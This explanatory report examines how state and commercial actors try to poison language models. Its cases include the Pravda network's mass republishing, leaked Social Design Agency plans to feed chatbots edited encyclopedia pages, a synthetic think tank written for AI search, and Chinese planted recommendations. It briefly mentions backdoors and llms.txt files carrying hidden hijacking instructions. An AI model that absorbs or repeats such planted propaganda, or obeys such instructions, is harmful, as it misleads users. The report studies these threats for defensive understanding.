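# Foreign data poisoning of AI systems and the risks of training on domestic social media content

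## How does text from the internet shape what an AI system says?

Data poisoning is the deliberate placing of text in an AI system's training data to change what the trained system does. People who warn of *foreign* data poisoning worry that a state, or a contractor working for it, publishes text that ends up in AI systems abroad and biases their answers. Another worry is that social media posts and comments by a country's own citizens enter the same systems, along with errors, prejudices and text from fake accounts. Both worries apply to large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next.

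An LLM can take in a web page during training, before release, which changes the model itself. A search tool can also find the page while the model is answering a user and add it to the model's input, which leaves the model unchanged. Much of the argument about propaganda in chatbots depends on which of these happened.

### From publication to answer

Suppose a regional news site publishes an article in English claiming that a foreign-owned mine has polluted a village's water. The article's route into an AI system starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves copies of the pages it reaches. Some AI companies run their own crawlers, but the best documented one belongs to Common Crawl, an American non-profit that has published a free archive of the web since 2007. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that the release for that month holds 2.14 billion pages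 from 40.2 million hosts, and that 0.7 billion of the addresses were new to the archive. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the whole collection at over 300 billion pages.

Developers build training corpora (the text on which they train models) largely from this archive. Paris et al. (2026), in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees*, list more than half a dozen public corpora that derive from it and trace the web portions of the training data for the GPT, Llama, Falcon and PaLM models to the same base. They also point out that no later filter can recover a page that the crawler never fetched. Large crawls favour wikis, news sites, blogs and platforms that host users' own writing, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). Site owners can also use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and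 Common Crawl says that it complies. Newspapers that sell their articles have more reason to block crawlers than outlets that want as many readers as possible.

Developers usually keep the next steps secret, but *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes them. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion Common Crawl documents, none later than December 31, 2024. Rules about web address, length, symbols, repetition, spam phrases and language (the team kept only English) removed 84.6% of them. Removing duplicates then cut 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The team removed both exact copies and near-copies, such as the same article under the headers of several sites, and kept the most recently crawled version of each. If fifty sites carry the mine article word for word, about one copy survives, but fifty rewritten versions might well all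 survive.

The developers of FineWeb, another large corpus, deduplicate less strictly. They remove copies only within each Common Crawl release, so a page that stays online can appear in the corpus once per release. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) extracted 118 million state media articles from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, of which 58 million were distinct.

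The Olmo team next sorted the surviving pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, using small classifiers that score how a text reads. It then chose how much of each topic to include, discarded low tiers, and repeated the best-scoring pages up to seven times. About 3.15 billion web documents reached the final mix, a little over 1% of the starting number, and they supplied 76% of its 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). None of these steps checks whether the claim about the mine is true or who paid for the article.

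Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses this mix. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it gave the actual next token probability *p*, its penalty is −log *p*, which is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0. The training program then adjusts each of the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, by a tiny amount in the direction that lowers the penalty. After training on the mine article, the model gives "fouled" a slightly higher probability in sentences about that mine and its water. Other articles that make the claim raise this probability further, while articles that deny it lower the probability. The weights hold the net effect of all these adjustments but no record of which pages caused them.

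A model can sometimes reproduce a single text nearly word for word, which suggests that the text was in its training corpus. This is called memorisation. To measure what it depends on, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained models of 1 and 8 billion weights on 100 or 500 billion tokens of English, after inserting book passages, biographies and test questions between 0 and 256 times each. The models memorised a text better when it appeared more often relative to the size of the corpus. For example, a password seen once was memorised better in the smaller corpus than in the larger one. Memorisation of text inserted only early in training could fade as training continued without it. Commercial corpora are many times larger, so the repetition counts do not transfer directly, but the experiment suggests that one obscure article is unlikely to leave much trace by itself.

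In post-training, the next stage, the developer uses example answers and feedback on the model's attempts to teach it to answer questions instead of just continuing text, and to refuse some requests. This changes the weights again, with far less text and much closer control. Post-training can teach a model to describe a claim as disputed, but it has no step that finds and removes what the model learned from a particular article.

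Finally, the page may reach the model through retrieval, in which software searches the web or a document store while the model is answering and adds what it finds to the model's input. This doesn't change the model's weights. A user who asks whether the village's water is safe may get an answer based on the mine article, even if the article never reached a training corpus.

### What lasts, who can remove it, and what the user sees

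Deleting a page from the web does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it, and the archived copy is almost as lasting. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025), Common Crawl's executive director, explains that the archive's files are immutable. On request, the organisation filters a publisher's pages out of later crawls and hides them from its public search tools, but it does not edit the old files. In the News/Media Alliance's *News Publishers Demand Accountability from Common Crawl Over Unauthorized Use of Content*, the trade group's president, Danielle Coffey, accuses Common Crawl of not removing content it has already taken. Press Gazette notes that *The Atlantic* found material from *The New York Times* still available after Common Crawl had agreed to remove it. The dispute is about copyright, but it matters as much for propaganda. If a government exposes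 a fake news site, the site's pages remain in the archive's old files and in every copy that developers have downloaded. Developers would have to remove the pages from their own training data and retrain their models to eliminate the influence fully.

The influence of retrieved text is easier to undo than that of training text. Once a page goes offline or a search tool stops listing it, it soon drops out of new answers, and the company that runs the chatbot can block a whole site without retraining the model. Site owners have some control too, because OpenAI runs one crawler for training and another for ChatGPT's search results, and a site can use its robots.txt file to allow either one and block the other. Changes to the search setting take effect in about a day. However, OpenAI warns that robots.txt rules may not apply when ChatGPT opens a page at a user's request.

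Chatbots that search usually list the pages they used. Readers can follow the links, and auditors have counted them to track citations of the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites. An answer drawn from the model's weights comes with no such list. If it repeats the mine story, the user has no reliable way to learn whether the claim came from one article or a thousand posts, or whether the model made it up.

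The routes also differ in strength. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026) compares facts placed in a model's prompt with the same facts trained into its weights by extra steps at answer time. The model recalled 80% of the facts in the prompt and 30% of those in the weights, and a single training step on a new fact did not improve recall. Pretraining is a different process, so the size of the gap may not be the same there. Retrieval can also help when the model has already trained on the text. In *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026), searching documents from a model's own pretraining corpus gave 72 to 92% of the benefit of searching documents it had never seen, for models of 728 million to 3 billion weights. A page that had little effect in training can therefore still have a considerable effect on an answer when a search retrieves it.

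### Poisoning, ordinary publishing and search manipulation

Public debate uses "poisoning" for different things, but in the strict sense it requires intent. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) defines it as the intentional manipulation of training datasets, pretrained models or the sources of knowledge that feed them. He contrasts it with an information operation, a coordinated effort, often by a state or its contractors, to shape what people believe. Unlike familiar propaganda, poisoning does not require people to see the text, only that an AI system take it in.

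LLM grooming means publishing large quantities of text so that language models will train on it or retrieve it. Businesses now openly do something similar, so intent alone doesn't show that the practice is hostile. Common Crawl itself advises companies to make sure their content is in AI training data. In its July 2026 crawl, it counted 584,107 files that follow llms.txt, a convention for site owners to supply text for language models to read. A few of those files contained hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. Hostile operations differ from marketing in using deception or concealing who is behind the text, and both are hard to detect from the text alone.

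Most state-made text in training corpora probably wasn't planted there to influence models. A government's news agency writes for human readers, publishes a great deal and charges nothing, so its articles turn up in any broad crawl. State-controlled media, whose editorial line a government sets, differ from publicly funded outlets with editorial independence, such as the BBC. Li and colleagues take their labels from State Media Monitor, a database that rates outlets on funding, ownership and editorial control. A state-controlled agency's report may be slanted, and may change a model's weights exactly as a planted article would. Calling it poisoning would still be a mistake, because the term implies that finding the culprits would solve the problem, when the remedy lies in how much of this text a developer chooses to include.

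Manipulating search results is older than LLMs. Hershkovitz lists link farms (sites built only to link to one another and so look important) and spam pages among the precursors of data poisoning. Now that chatbots search the web, raising a page's ranking can change their answers the same day, without affecting training. Unreliable sources can also dominate search results without manipulation when there is a data void, a topic on which little reliable text exists. *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, an audit in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, attributes most of the Kremlin-linked citations it found to data voids, but notes that someone may create a void on purpose.

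### Whose "foreign", whose "domestic"

Whether a text is foreign or domestic depends on the country in question. Suppose a villager posts about a local mine on an American platform. The post is domestic speech to the villager's own government, but to an American official it is foreign text that will be used to train an American company's model. If the villager also pasted in a paragraph from a neighbouring state's broadcaster, the post would contain foreign words from a domestic account, and a rule that covered only foreign or only domestic text would apply to just part of it.

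Whether a state outlet is domestic or foreign also depends on the reader's country. Voice of America is a government-funded outlet to Americans and a foreign state's outlet to everyone else. State Media Monitor moved its parent agency from the independent to the controlled side of its scale in 2025. Li and colleagues infer audience from language, treating a country's English articles as aimed abroad and the rest as aimed at home. They acknowledge that in English-speaking countries one article can serve both audiences.

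### Why a language with little text is easier to influence

English makes up nearly half of a typical month's Common Crawl, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*. Many languages have very little text there, so new material makes up a much larger share of their total. If a publisher added 50 differently worded pages about a mine in one of those languages, they would be a much larger share of its text than the same number of pages would be in English.

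| | Large language | Small language |
|---|---|---|
| Pages before | 10,000 | 100 |
| Of these, pages about the mine | 100 | 2 |
| Pages added, all about the mine | 50 | 50 |
| Added pages as a share of all pages | 0.5% | 33% |
| Added pages as a share of pages about the mine | 33% | 96% |

The publisher would have to write 5,000 pages to account for a third of all pages in the large language. Retrieval makes the imbalance worse, because when a search returns ten pages about the mine in the small language, the publisher wrote at least eight of them.

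These calculations ignore the possibility that a multilingual model carries over what it learned about the mine from English. Wei and colleagues varied the size of whole English corpora, so applying their result to a text's share of one language within a mixed corpus is an inference, though a natural one. The invented small language is still plausible, because Li and colleagues found that the outlets of one or a few states supply between 5 and 18% of the pages in several languages with little web text. Since December 2024, Common Crawl has invited speakers of languages other than English to help widen its coverage, but this can add independent pages only where they exist.

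## Who publishes text in order to influence AI systems?

The Pravda network is a set of websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. It has no connection to the Soviet newspaper of the same name. It publishes far more than the thousands of pages it would take to fill the web in a small language with one message. VIGINUM, the French government agency that watches for foreign interference online, exposed 193 of the sites in February 2024 and named the operation Portal Kombat. In *Taming the Machines*, Andreyeva identifies the operator as TigerWeb, a firm in Crimea headed by Yevgeny Shevchenko.

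Shevchenko builds websites for a living and gets them to rank well in search engines. The EK Stratcom Centre, a group of exiled Russian professionals that advises Western governments, has published a biography of him, which the Czech site Volný summarises. He worked briefly in 2015 and 2016 for a state company that ran official websites in Russian-occupied Crimea. In 2019 he registered TigerWeb and received 1.3 million roubles from Yandex, the Russian search company. He began building the network after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and 41 new domains went live between April and December 2022. The European Union sanctioned him in July 2025.

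Counts of the network's output differ. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* gives 3.6 million articles for 2024, from about 150 sites. *Russia's Pravda network in numbers*, from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), gives just over 3.7 million for all years up to its count. The two figures can't both be complete, because the sites were already publishing before 2024. The yearly figure may be an estimate from a shorter period, and DFRLab left out some sites aimed at individual Ukrainian cities. By DFRLab's count, France received the most articles (394,400), followed by Germany (376,700), Ukraine (270,300), Moldova (244,700) and Serbia (228,900). Moldova has about 2.4 million people, so it received far more articles per person than France or Germany.

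The sites consist almost entirely of republished Telegram posts and articles from Russian outlets. DFRLab traced 59,000 articles to the tabloid *Komsomolskaya Pravda* and 54,000 to the state broadcaster RT. The United States, Canada and the EU have restricted or sanctioned many of these outlets, so the network makes their text available again under other names. For DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), the research company CheckFirst collected Wikipedia articles that linked to the network and found that contributors had steadily used its pages as sources.

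Hardly anyone reads the sites directly. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that one of the network's English sites averaged 955 unique visitors a month and the network's site about NATO averaged 1,006, according to the Ukrainian outlet United24 Media. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit that studies disinformation, found that the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers each.

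In February 2025 the American Sunlight Project argued that because the network publishes about three million articles a year and makes almost no effort to win human readers, it must have another audience, most likely the software that collects text for AI systems. It called the strategy LLM grooming. NewsGuard went further a month later, when it published an audit of ten chatbots. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that NewsGuard's researchers considered influencing chatbots the network's main goal, not a side effect of flooding the web. Nina Jankowicz, who heads the American Sunlight Project, was a little more careful, speaking in PCtipp's *KI fällt auf Moskaus Fake-News-Lawine rein* of the network's "potential" to influence AI systems.

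### NDR's analysis of the German site

Volný reports a 2026 investigation of the network's German site by the German public broadcaster NDR, in which data journalist Katharina Bews analysed hundreds of thousands of the site's articles. The site has published more than 800,000 articles in the three years since it began in June 2023, or roughly 730 a day. In June 2026 it averaged about 100 a day, so its output seems to have fallen far below its peak.

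Telegram channels made up 80% of the site's sources. Some belong to Russian state media such as RT, while others are obscure accounts with names like "Lame Duck" and "The Chancellor's Daddy". The articles present Russia favourably and Germany as a dying country in economic crisis. Bews also found entirely made-up stories, deepfake photographs and translation errors. She concluded that the site's main audience was chatbots, not people.

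NDR's journalists then gave chatbots 30 queries, and the chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in two cases. With so few queries, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, even if the queries had been a random sample of what Germans ask. Counting citations may also miss some of the influence, since the journalists point out that the network uses Wikipedia too, and a chatbot that cites a Wikipedia article doesn't list that article's own sources. An operation can try to influence chatbots and mostly fail, so two citations in 30 neither support nor undermine Bews's conclusion about the operation's purpose.

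### Does a tiny readership show that machines are the audience?

The Pravda network's lack of readers is the main evidence offered that it writes for AI systems, but it is not good evidence, because most propaganda fails to find an audience. *Einflussnahme auf Landtagswahlen* (Bernhard, 2026) found that Matryoshka, a Russian campaign that spread fake media reports before German state elections, reached almost nobody, though its targets were presumably voters.

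Money could also explain the volume. Software that copies Telegram posts makes each extra article nearly free, and a contractor whose client judges it by the number of sites or articles has a reason to publish millions of pages whether or not anyone reads them. If TigerWeb works on such terms, the volume of its output is weak evidence of who the audience is.

Another possibility, suggested by Shevchenko's background, is that the sites exist to rank highly in search results. Andreyeva describes them as heavily optimised for search engines, and links from Wikipedia can make a site look more authoritative. But high-ranking pages attract both people and chatbots that search the web, and the work needed to reach either is largely the same, so we can't infer from the search optimisation which of the two the operators had in mind. Nor can we infer it from their republishing of sanctioned outlets,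 which would be useful to the Kremlin even without chatbots.

Chatbots were probably not the network's original target, because it began expanding in April 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November. The operators may have added AI systems as a target later, when chatbots became popular, without changing the pages. Some features of the sites also make sense only for human readers. Aksyonova, writing for the Ukrainian media watchdog Detector Media, notes that the German articles now ask readers to subscribe to the network's channel on the messaging app Max. Aksyonova still thinks the articles serve both to reach people and to poison AI systems.

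Direct statements are better evidence than traffic figures, and the most explicit come from John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff from Florida who fled to Russia in 2016 to avoid prosecution and later received asylum. According to Basic Thinking (2025), Dougan announced the strategy of influencing AI systems at the beginning of 2025. The EK Stratcom Centre tentatively says that he probably contributed to the Pravda network's influence on AI. In November 2026 a hack of his systems made more evidence public. Bernhard (2026) reports in *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* that the files reveal who financed Dougan and how extensively he worked for Russia. In *Dougan-Leak*, Wannenmacher (2026) describes plans in the files for pro-Russian content and AI. The leak strengthens the case that people who work for Russia want to change what chatbots tell their users, but it doesn't follow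 that TigerWeb built its sites for that purpose or that Dougan ever directed them.

### What the Project 2026 documents contain

Written plans exist for another Russian contractor, the Social Design Agency (SDA), a private Moscow firm that the US, the UK and the EU have sanctioned for supporting Kremlin disinformation. Bloomberg News obtained 73 leaked SDA files, dated between May 2023 and April 2026, including project proposals and screenshots of chats. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes a programme, Project 2026, to build Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks that would shape what people and chatbots understand about politics.

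Most of the files carry no SDA logo, but there are good reasons to think they are genuine. European officials and researchers recognised the style of earlier SDA documents, some of which the US Justice Department published in 2024. Bloomberg used historical records of internet addresses to confirm that 42 websites in the screenshots had existed, and nearly all had shared one Russian address. Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University who studied the earlier leak, also believes the new one is real, according to *Russland weitet verdeckte Operationen gegen Deutschland aus*, a summary of reporting by the German news site t-online. Germany's domestic intelligence agency told t-online that it knew of the leak and was still evaluating it.

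Even a genuine plan may describe work that nobody did, so the table below separates what the agency's planners wrote from what Bloomberg's reporters found online.

| Project | In the leaked plans | Found online |
|---|---|---|
| Reference site for Armenia | A clone of Wikipedia with invented crimes by a leading politician, hosted in Turkey, with 5,000 daily visitors within three months | Three sites with pages copied from Russian-language Wikipedia, which their provider suspended on June 9, 2026 |
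| Reference site for Germany | More than 200,000 pages already made, and monthly quotas for edited articles and AI platforms | No site that reporters could identify, because the plan named none |
| Fake think tanks | Invented institutes that publish Kremlin-friendly analysis | A site for a "World Center for Strategic Studies", which rewrites articles from established journals |
| Tracking of opinion leaders | A database of 10,000 accounts, to help place 2,000 social media messages | Similar tracking sites for the UK and Germany |

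The link between the Armenian sites and the agency is circumstantial, though fairly strong. All three sites were registered in January 2026, before the SDA proposal of April 14, so they may have been an early version or a separate effort. One of them used a host with an office in Turkey, as the proposal had recommended. Websites run by SNG-Media, a group that works with the agency, also credited photographs to that site even though the pictures were available elsewhere. The site's page on the Armenian diaspora matched the Russian Wikipedia's except that it lacked references to the end of the Soviet Union. Baker and Bengani report no chatbot answer that drew on any of the three sites. Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, won the June election decisively despite the false stories about him.

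The evidence of intent is strongest for Germany, though there is less evidence there than elsewhere that the plans were carried out. A planning document of January 15, 2026, set a goal of "training" six AI platforms a month with edited articles. According to Watson's *Geheime Dokumente enthüllen*, which carries t-online's findings, the planners wanted ChatGPT and similar systems to draw on these articles when Germans asked questions, and wrote that the servers were already running. Bloomberg reports a quota of 100 edited articles a month aimed at search engines, whereas t-online reports about 500 edited by hand and 200 optimised for search. Deutschlandfunk's *Russland will Propaganda über KI-Plattformen streuen* (2026) describes the 500 as new pages to be added each month.

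Even at the larger quota of 500 articles a month, staff would have edited 6,000 in a year, or 3% of the site's reported 200,000 pages. The rest would presumably be ordinary copies of Wikipedia, which would mainly make the altered pages look trustworthy. A developer who removes duplicates, as the Olmo team did, would discard much of that copied text.

The planners probably didn't mean "training" in its technical sense either. Outsiders can't start a training run at OpenAI or Google, and developers don't rebuild their models from scratch every month. A monthly target makes more sense if the planners meant getting chatbots' search tools to return the articles, in which case the project would depend on retrieval.

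The SDA also wrote for human readers. Its staff planned to track which pages of the Armenian encyclopedia attracted the most visitors and add their own narratives there. Jacob Rogers, a lawyer at the Wikimedia Foundation, which supports Wikipedia, doubts that such a site would attract many visitors, because copies of Wikipedia rarely find enough editors to stay up to date. Low traffic matters less for influencing chatbots, since their search tools can return pages that few people have visited. Katerina Sedova, a former US State Department official, thinks English-language chatbots may be able to protect themselves, but worries about smaller languages for which companies employ few specialists able to recognise a manipulative source.

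Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, cites the SDA's monthly quotas and concludes that Russia's intent "is not in dispute", though the effect of these operations remains an open question. That conclusion is nearly right for the SDA. The agency's plans name AI systems as a target, and chats among the files show a Kremlin official discussing funding and approvals. But the SDA is also a contractor with services to sell. It counted 86 million views for one fake story, about luxury flats for the Ukrainian president's mother, and 10 million of these came from 19 people it listed as its own contractors. Such a firm has reason to promise results with AI when its clients are interested in AI. Its quotas show what it offered to do, and probably what its clients wanted, but they aren't a record of work done. They also don't show the purpose of the Pravda network, which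 a different company runs.

### Work for governments other than Russia's

Russia has attracted most of the attention, but a project funded by Israel offers clearer evidence about its intended audience than the Pravda network does. The Hanover Institute for Public Policy appeared online in the summer of 2026 and published more than 100 articles in less than a month. Piro, an American advertising firm, runs it. Politico first reported on the institute, and *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* (Gault, 2026) examined its site. Every headline is a question that a user might type into a chatbot, such as "Why Is Israel Seen as the Aggressor?" The articles have no named authors and cite real sources without linking to them. Gault tested three articles with Pangram, a tool that detects machine-written text, and it rated everything except the bibliographies as AI-written.

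Gault infers from the site's llms.txt file, and from Piro's other business, that the articles are meant for chatbots. The file alone is weak evidence, because many ordinary companies publish one. Piro's business is stronger evidence, because the firm openly sells a service for shaping what chatbots tell people about a client. Daniel Rosenberg, a co-founder, advertised it on LinkedIn with the warning "If the models don't understand your story, they'll tell someone else's." Piro's website describes two audiences, the model that decides whether to cite a page and the person who reads the answer. Even here, targeting machines and targeting people partly overlap, because the firm wants to reach people through the model.

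Unlike the Pravda network, Hanover discloses who is behind it. American law requires firms that do this kind of work for foreign governments to register with the Department of Justice, and the institute states that a notice at the bottom of each page names the registrant. A reader who opens the page can learn who paid for it, but a chatbot that summarises the article may leave the notice out. According to press reports, an earlier US filing, from 2025, covered work for Israel on ChatGPT's answers.

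In other cases, people have influenced sources that chatbots use, but not necessarily in order to influence chatbots. beSpacific's *London PR firm rewrites Wikipedia for governments and billionaires* (2026) describes an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which found that partners at a London public relations firm had ordered paid edits to Wikipedia. Chatbots and AI search summaries rely heavily on Wikipedia, so the edits could reach their users. But clients had reasons to want a flattering Wikipedia page long before chatbots existed.

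It is similarly unclear whether Glassbridge, Google's name for a group of Chinese public relations companies, publishes in order to influence AI systems. These companies run sites that pose as independent news outlets and carry pro-Beijing articles. In 2024, Google described the group as part of a digital marketing business that serves paying clients, which would explain the articles even if the companies had no plan to reach AI systems. The publishers' intent doesn't determine whether pages from Glassbridge or the Pravda network ended up in Common Crawl.

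Andreyeva found no comparable large effort by Iran or North Korea to contaminate AI models, although both use AI to translate and write propaganda. She thinks Russia depends on this strategy because it has no chatbot of its own that can compete worldwide, and so can only influence foreign ones from outside. According to researchers who studied state media and chatbots, "there is every reason to believe" that more governments will try this in future, if they haven't begun already (Fortune, 2026).

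### China's commercial trade in chatbot answers

Businesses, as well as states, publish text to influence AI systems. In April 2026 a covert trade came to light in China in which businesses plant false material to change what AI systems tell their users. *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, lists the harms as misleading recommendations that cost consumers money or endanger their health, disrupted markets, and threats to political and data security. The OECD classified the case as an incident rather than a hazard, which means it judged that harm had already occurred.

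The entry is thin evidence for the scale of the trade. An AI system wrote its summary, which identifies neither the sellers nor their customers and gives no figures. The entry also groups together two quite different practices, false product recommendations and backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a model shows only when it meets a particular trigger. False recommendations can reach a chatbot through its search tool. Inserting a backdoor generally requires tampering with a model's training data or weights, which is much harder than getting a web page into search results. If the trade consists mostly of fake recommendations, it would harm consumers without altering any model.

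The commercial motive also matters when judging foreign operations. Piro sells its service to both brands and a government, and a Chinese firm that can push a product into a chatbot's answers could take on a political client. The OECD entry cites foreign interference and cross-border exploitation as risks that make the trade more dangerous, and Chinese ministries have also warned about poisoned data. An investigator who finds thousands of planted pages may therefore be looking at an advertising campaign, a state operation, or a contractor that does both.

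## Has state-made text reached the training data?

State-made text has reached at least some training data. Most of what researchers have found comes from news agencies and broadcasters that openly belong to a government, and they have found much less from covert operations such as the Pravda network. To influence a model through training, a page has to enter an archive such as Common Crawl, pass the developer's filters and be included in the training run, and even then it may not change the model's answers. There is less evidence about each later step, because anyone can search Common Crawl but few companies publish what they train on.

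### Pages in the archive

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, searched Common Crawl for pages from 326 domains, including Chinese government sites and state media, and found pages from 325 of them. This doesn't show how much text the sites contribute, since a domain with one archived page counts as much as a domain with a million. The search also has no baseline, and because Common Crawl's August 2026 release covers 40.2 million hosts, a search for 326 well-established sites from almost any country would probably find nearly all of them.

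According to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline*, published in April 2026, Common Crawl's entire archive held 37 articles from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site publishes a sitemap, a file that lists the addresses of its pages, which makes it easy for crawlers to collect them without following links.

Forty thousand pages is about 0.002% of the roughly 2 billion in a single release, and the site was growing much faster than the archive's copy of it. The count doesn't support DFRLab's confidence that the pages "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy, because it covers the raw archive, before any developer has filtered it. DFRLab's concern about languages with less text is better founded, but the count covers only the English site.

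An archived page can also be missing its article. Many sites run by Glassbridge, the group of Chinese public relations companies, load their articles with JavaScript, which runs in the reader's browser after the page opens. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run JavaScript, so it saved these pages without their articles. DFRLab checked several of them and found no article text. A count of archived Glassbridge addresses would therefore greatly overstate how much of its propaganda a model could learn from.

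### State media after filtering

Li and colleagues examined corpora that developers could train on directly. They took a list of outlets from State Media Monitor, used a language model to suggest the outlets' web addresses, and checked the suggestions by hand. They then extracted every page from those addresses in FineWeb, which covers English from 2013 to 2025, and FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to 2024. After dropping countries and languages with few pages, they had 118 million articles from 136 countries in 114 languages.

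About 79 million of the articles are in English, but only 21 million are distinct, so each distinct article appears almost four times on average. In experiments by Wei and colleagues, models memorised repeated text more easily, so an old article that has stayed online is more likely to be memorised than a page planted last month.

State media nevertheless supplied only 0.36% of the English corpus's pages in 2013, 0.6% in early 2017 and 0.19% in 2025. The biggest change was in the mix of outlets. State-controlled outlets' share of the state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, while the share from independent outlets fell sharply. The approximate page counts in the last two rows of the table are products of the published figures.

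| English FineWeb release | May 2013 | December 2016 | May 2022 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pages | 215 million | 252 million | 326 million | 197 million |
| State media as a share of all pages | 0.36% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.19% |
| Controlled outlets as a share of state media pages | 39% | 61% | 62% | 93% |
| Pages from controlled outlets | 300,000 | 900,000 | 400,000 | 350,000 |
| Pages from independent outlets | 470,000 | 550,000 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

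The rise to 93% happened in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled while the number from independent ones held steady. From 2024 the number of independent pages fell several-fold, which Li and colleagues attribute to publishers blocking crawlers, while the number of controlled pages changed much less. The corpus held only slightly more state-controlled text in 2025 than in 2013, and that text makes up most of the state media pages mainly because so many independent pages have disappeared. Publishers' objections to AI can't explain the whole loss, however, since both kinds of page had already become much scarcer between 2016 and 2022.

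### What happens when reputable publishers opt out

Evidence from robots.txt files supports the explanation for the second jump. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, as rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. According to old copies of the files in the Internet Archive, 4.8% of the reputable sites barred Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, in September 2023. The share rose to 32.8% by January 2024 and 48.3% by May 2025, when only 3.1% of the misinformation sites barred it.

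In FineWeb, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from about 70% at the end of 2023 to above 80% in the first release of 2024.

When sites block crawlers, the mix of sites that crawlers can collect changes even if nobody publishes anything new. Misinformation sites make up 17% of the sites on the two lists. If the May 2025 blocking rates held for every site, they would make up 28% of those still open to CCBot. This estimate counts sites, not pages, and assumes that crawlers obey robots.txt files. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check that assumption or examine any training set.

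Their second measurement suggests that the gap in access may be smaller than the robots.txt files imply. Some servers refuse requests from crawlers they don't want. When the researchers sent requests under the name of Anthropic's ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused them. Under the name Anthropic-AI, the figures were 18.0% and 10.2%. The researchers did not run this test for CCBot, so it's unclear how many misinformation sites Common Crawl can't reach.

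### Which states, and in which languages

"State-controlled" does not mean "hostile". The United States has the most English pages, 15.7 million, and 58.3% of them are labelled state-controlled. The share is this high because Li and colleagues applied State Media Monitor's 2025 labels to every year, including its reclassification of Voice of America's parent agency. American broadcasters therefore supply about 9.2 million controlled pages, more than Russia's 8.26 million. Singapore, South Africa and Qatar, the home of Al Jazeera, each have more than China's 2.35 million. Russia and China together account for about 13% of the English state media pages.

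With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the relabelling did not produce the trend. The newer labels make the early years look more controlled than they were. For example, a Voice of America article from 2013 counts as controlled because of a judgement made in 2025.

The shares are far higher in some languages with little text on the web. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2, 8.3% of Turkmen and 7.8% of Belarusian, compared with 1.0% of Russian and 0.2% of Chinese. Russian and Chinese state media publish a great deal, but other text in those languages dilutes it. The Uyghur corpus has only 166,000 pages, so fewer than 30,000 state media pages make up 17.8% of it.

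Some of this Uyghur text may not come from Beijing. The language totals combine outlets from every country, and Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, also publishes in Uyghur. Outlets labelled as controlled published 58.5% of the Uyghur state media pages, and outlets with no label published the rest.

State media also supply a high share of pages in some small languages served by independent state broadcasters, such as Māori (6.8%) and Scottish Gaelic (6.4%). In Hausa, a West African language, the share is 7.0%, nearly all from independent outlets. The dataset classes all the Nigerian and Ghanaian outlets as controlled, so most of the Hausa state-media text probably comes from foreign broadcasters such as the BBC. If so, much of the trustworthy Hausa news in training data is foreign state media.

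One side of a dispute can get far more coverage than the other. Russia has about 50 times as many English state media pages as Ukraine. Li and colleagues extracted factual statements from 269,001 articles by controlled outlets in the two countries and grouped them by topic. More than 1,100 of the 1,476 English topics contained statements only from Russian outlets. Where both sides covered an event, they often worded it differently. For example, a Russian article states that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one states that Russia annexed it.

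The imbalance was much smaller in the two countries' own languages, where 236 of 247 topics had statements from both sides. But the comparison leaves out private and independent news outlets, which also write about Crimea, so the training data for a model that uses FineWeb would include much more than these two sets of articles.

### What a count of state media pages misses

The 118 million figure counts pages by who published them, whether or not they contain propaganda. The dataset's sample articles include one from Azerbaijan's state news agency about honey, one from a Qatari newspaper about Manchester United, and one from a South African site about an album by the singer Davido. State outlets publish many such articles, and the count includes all of them.

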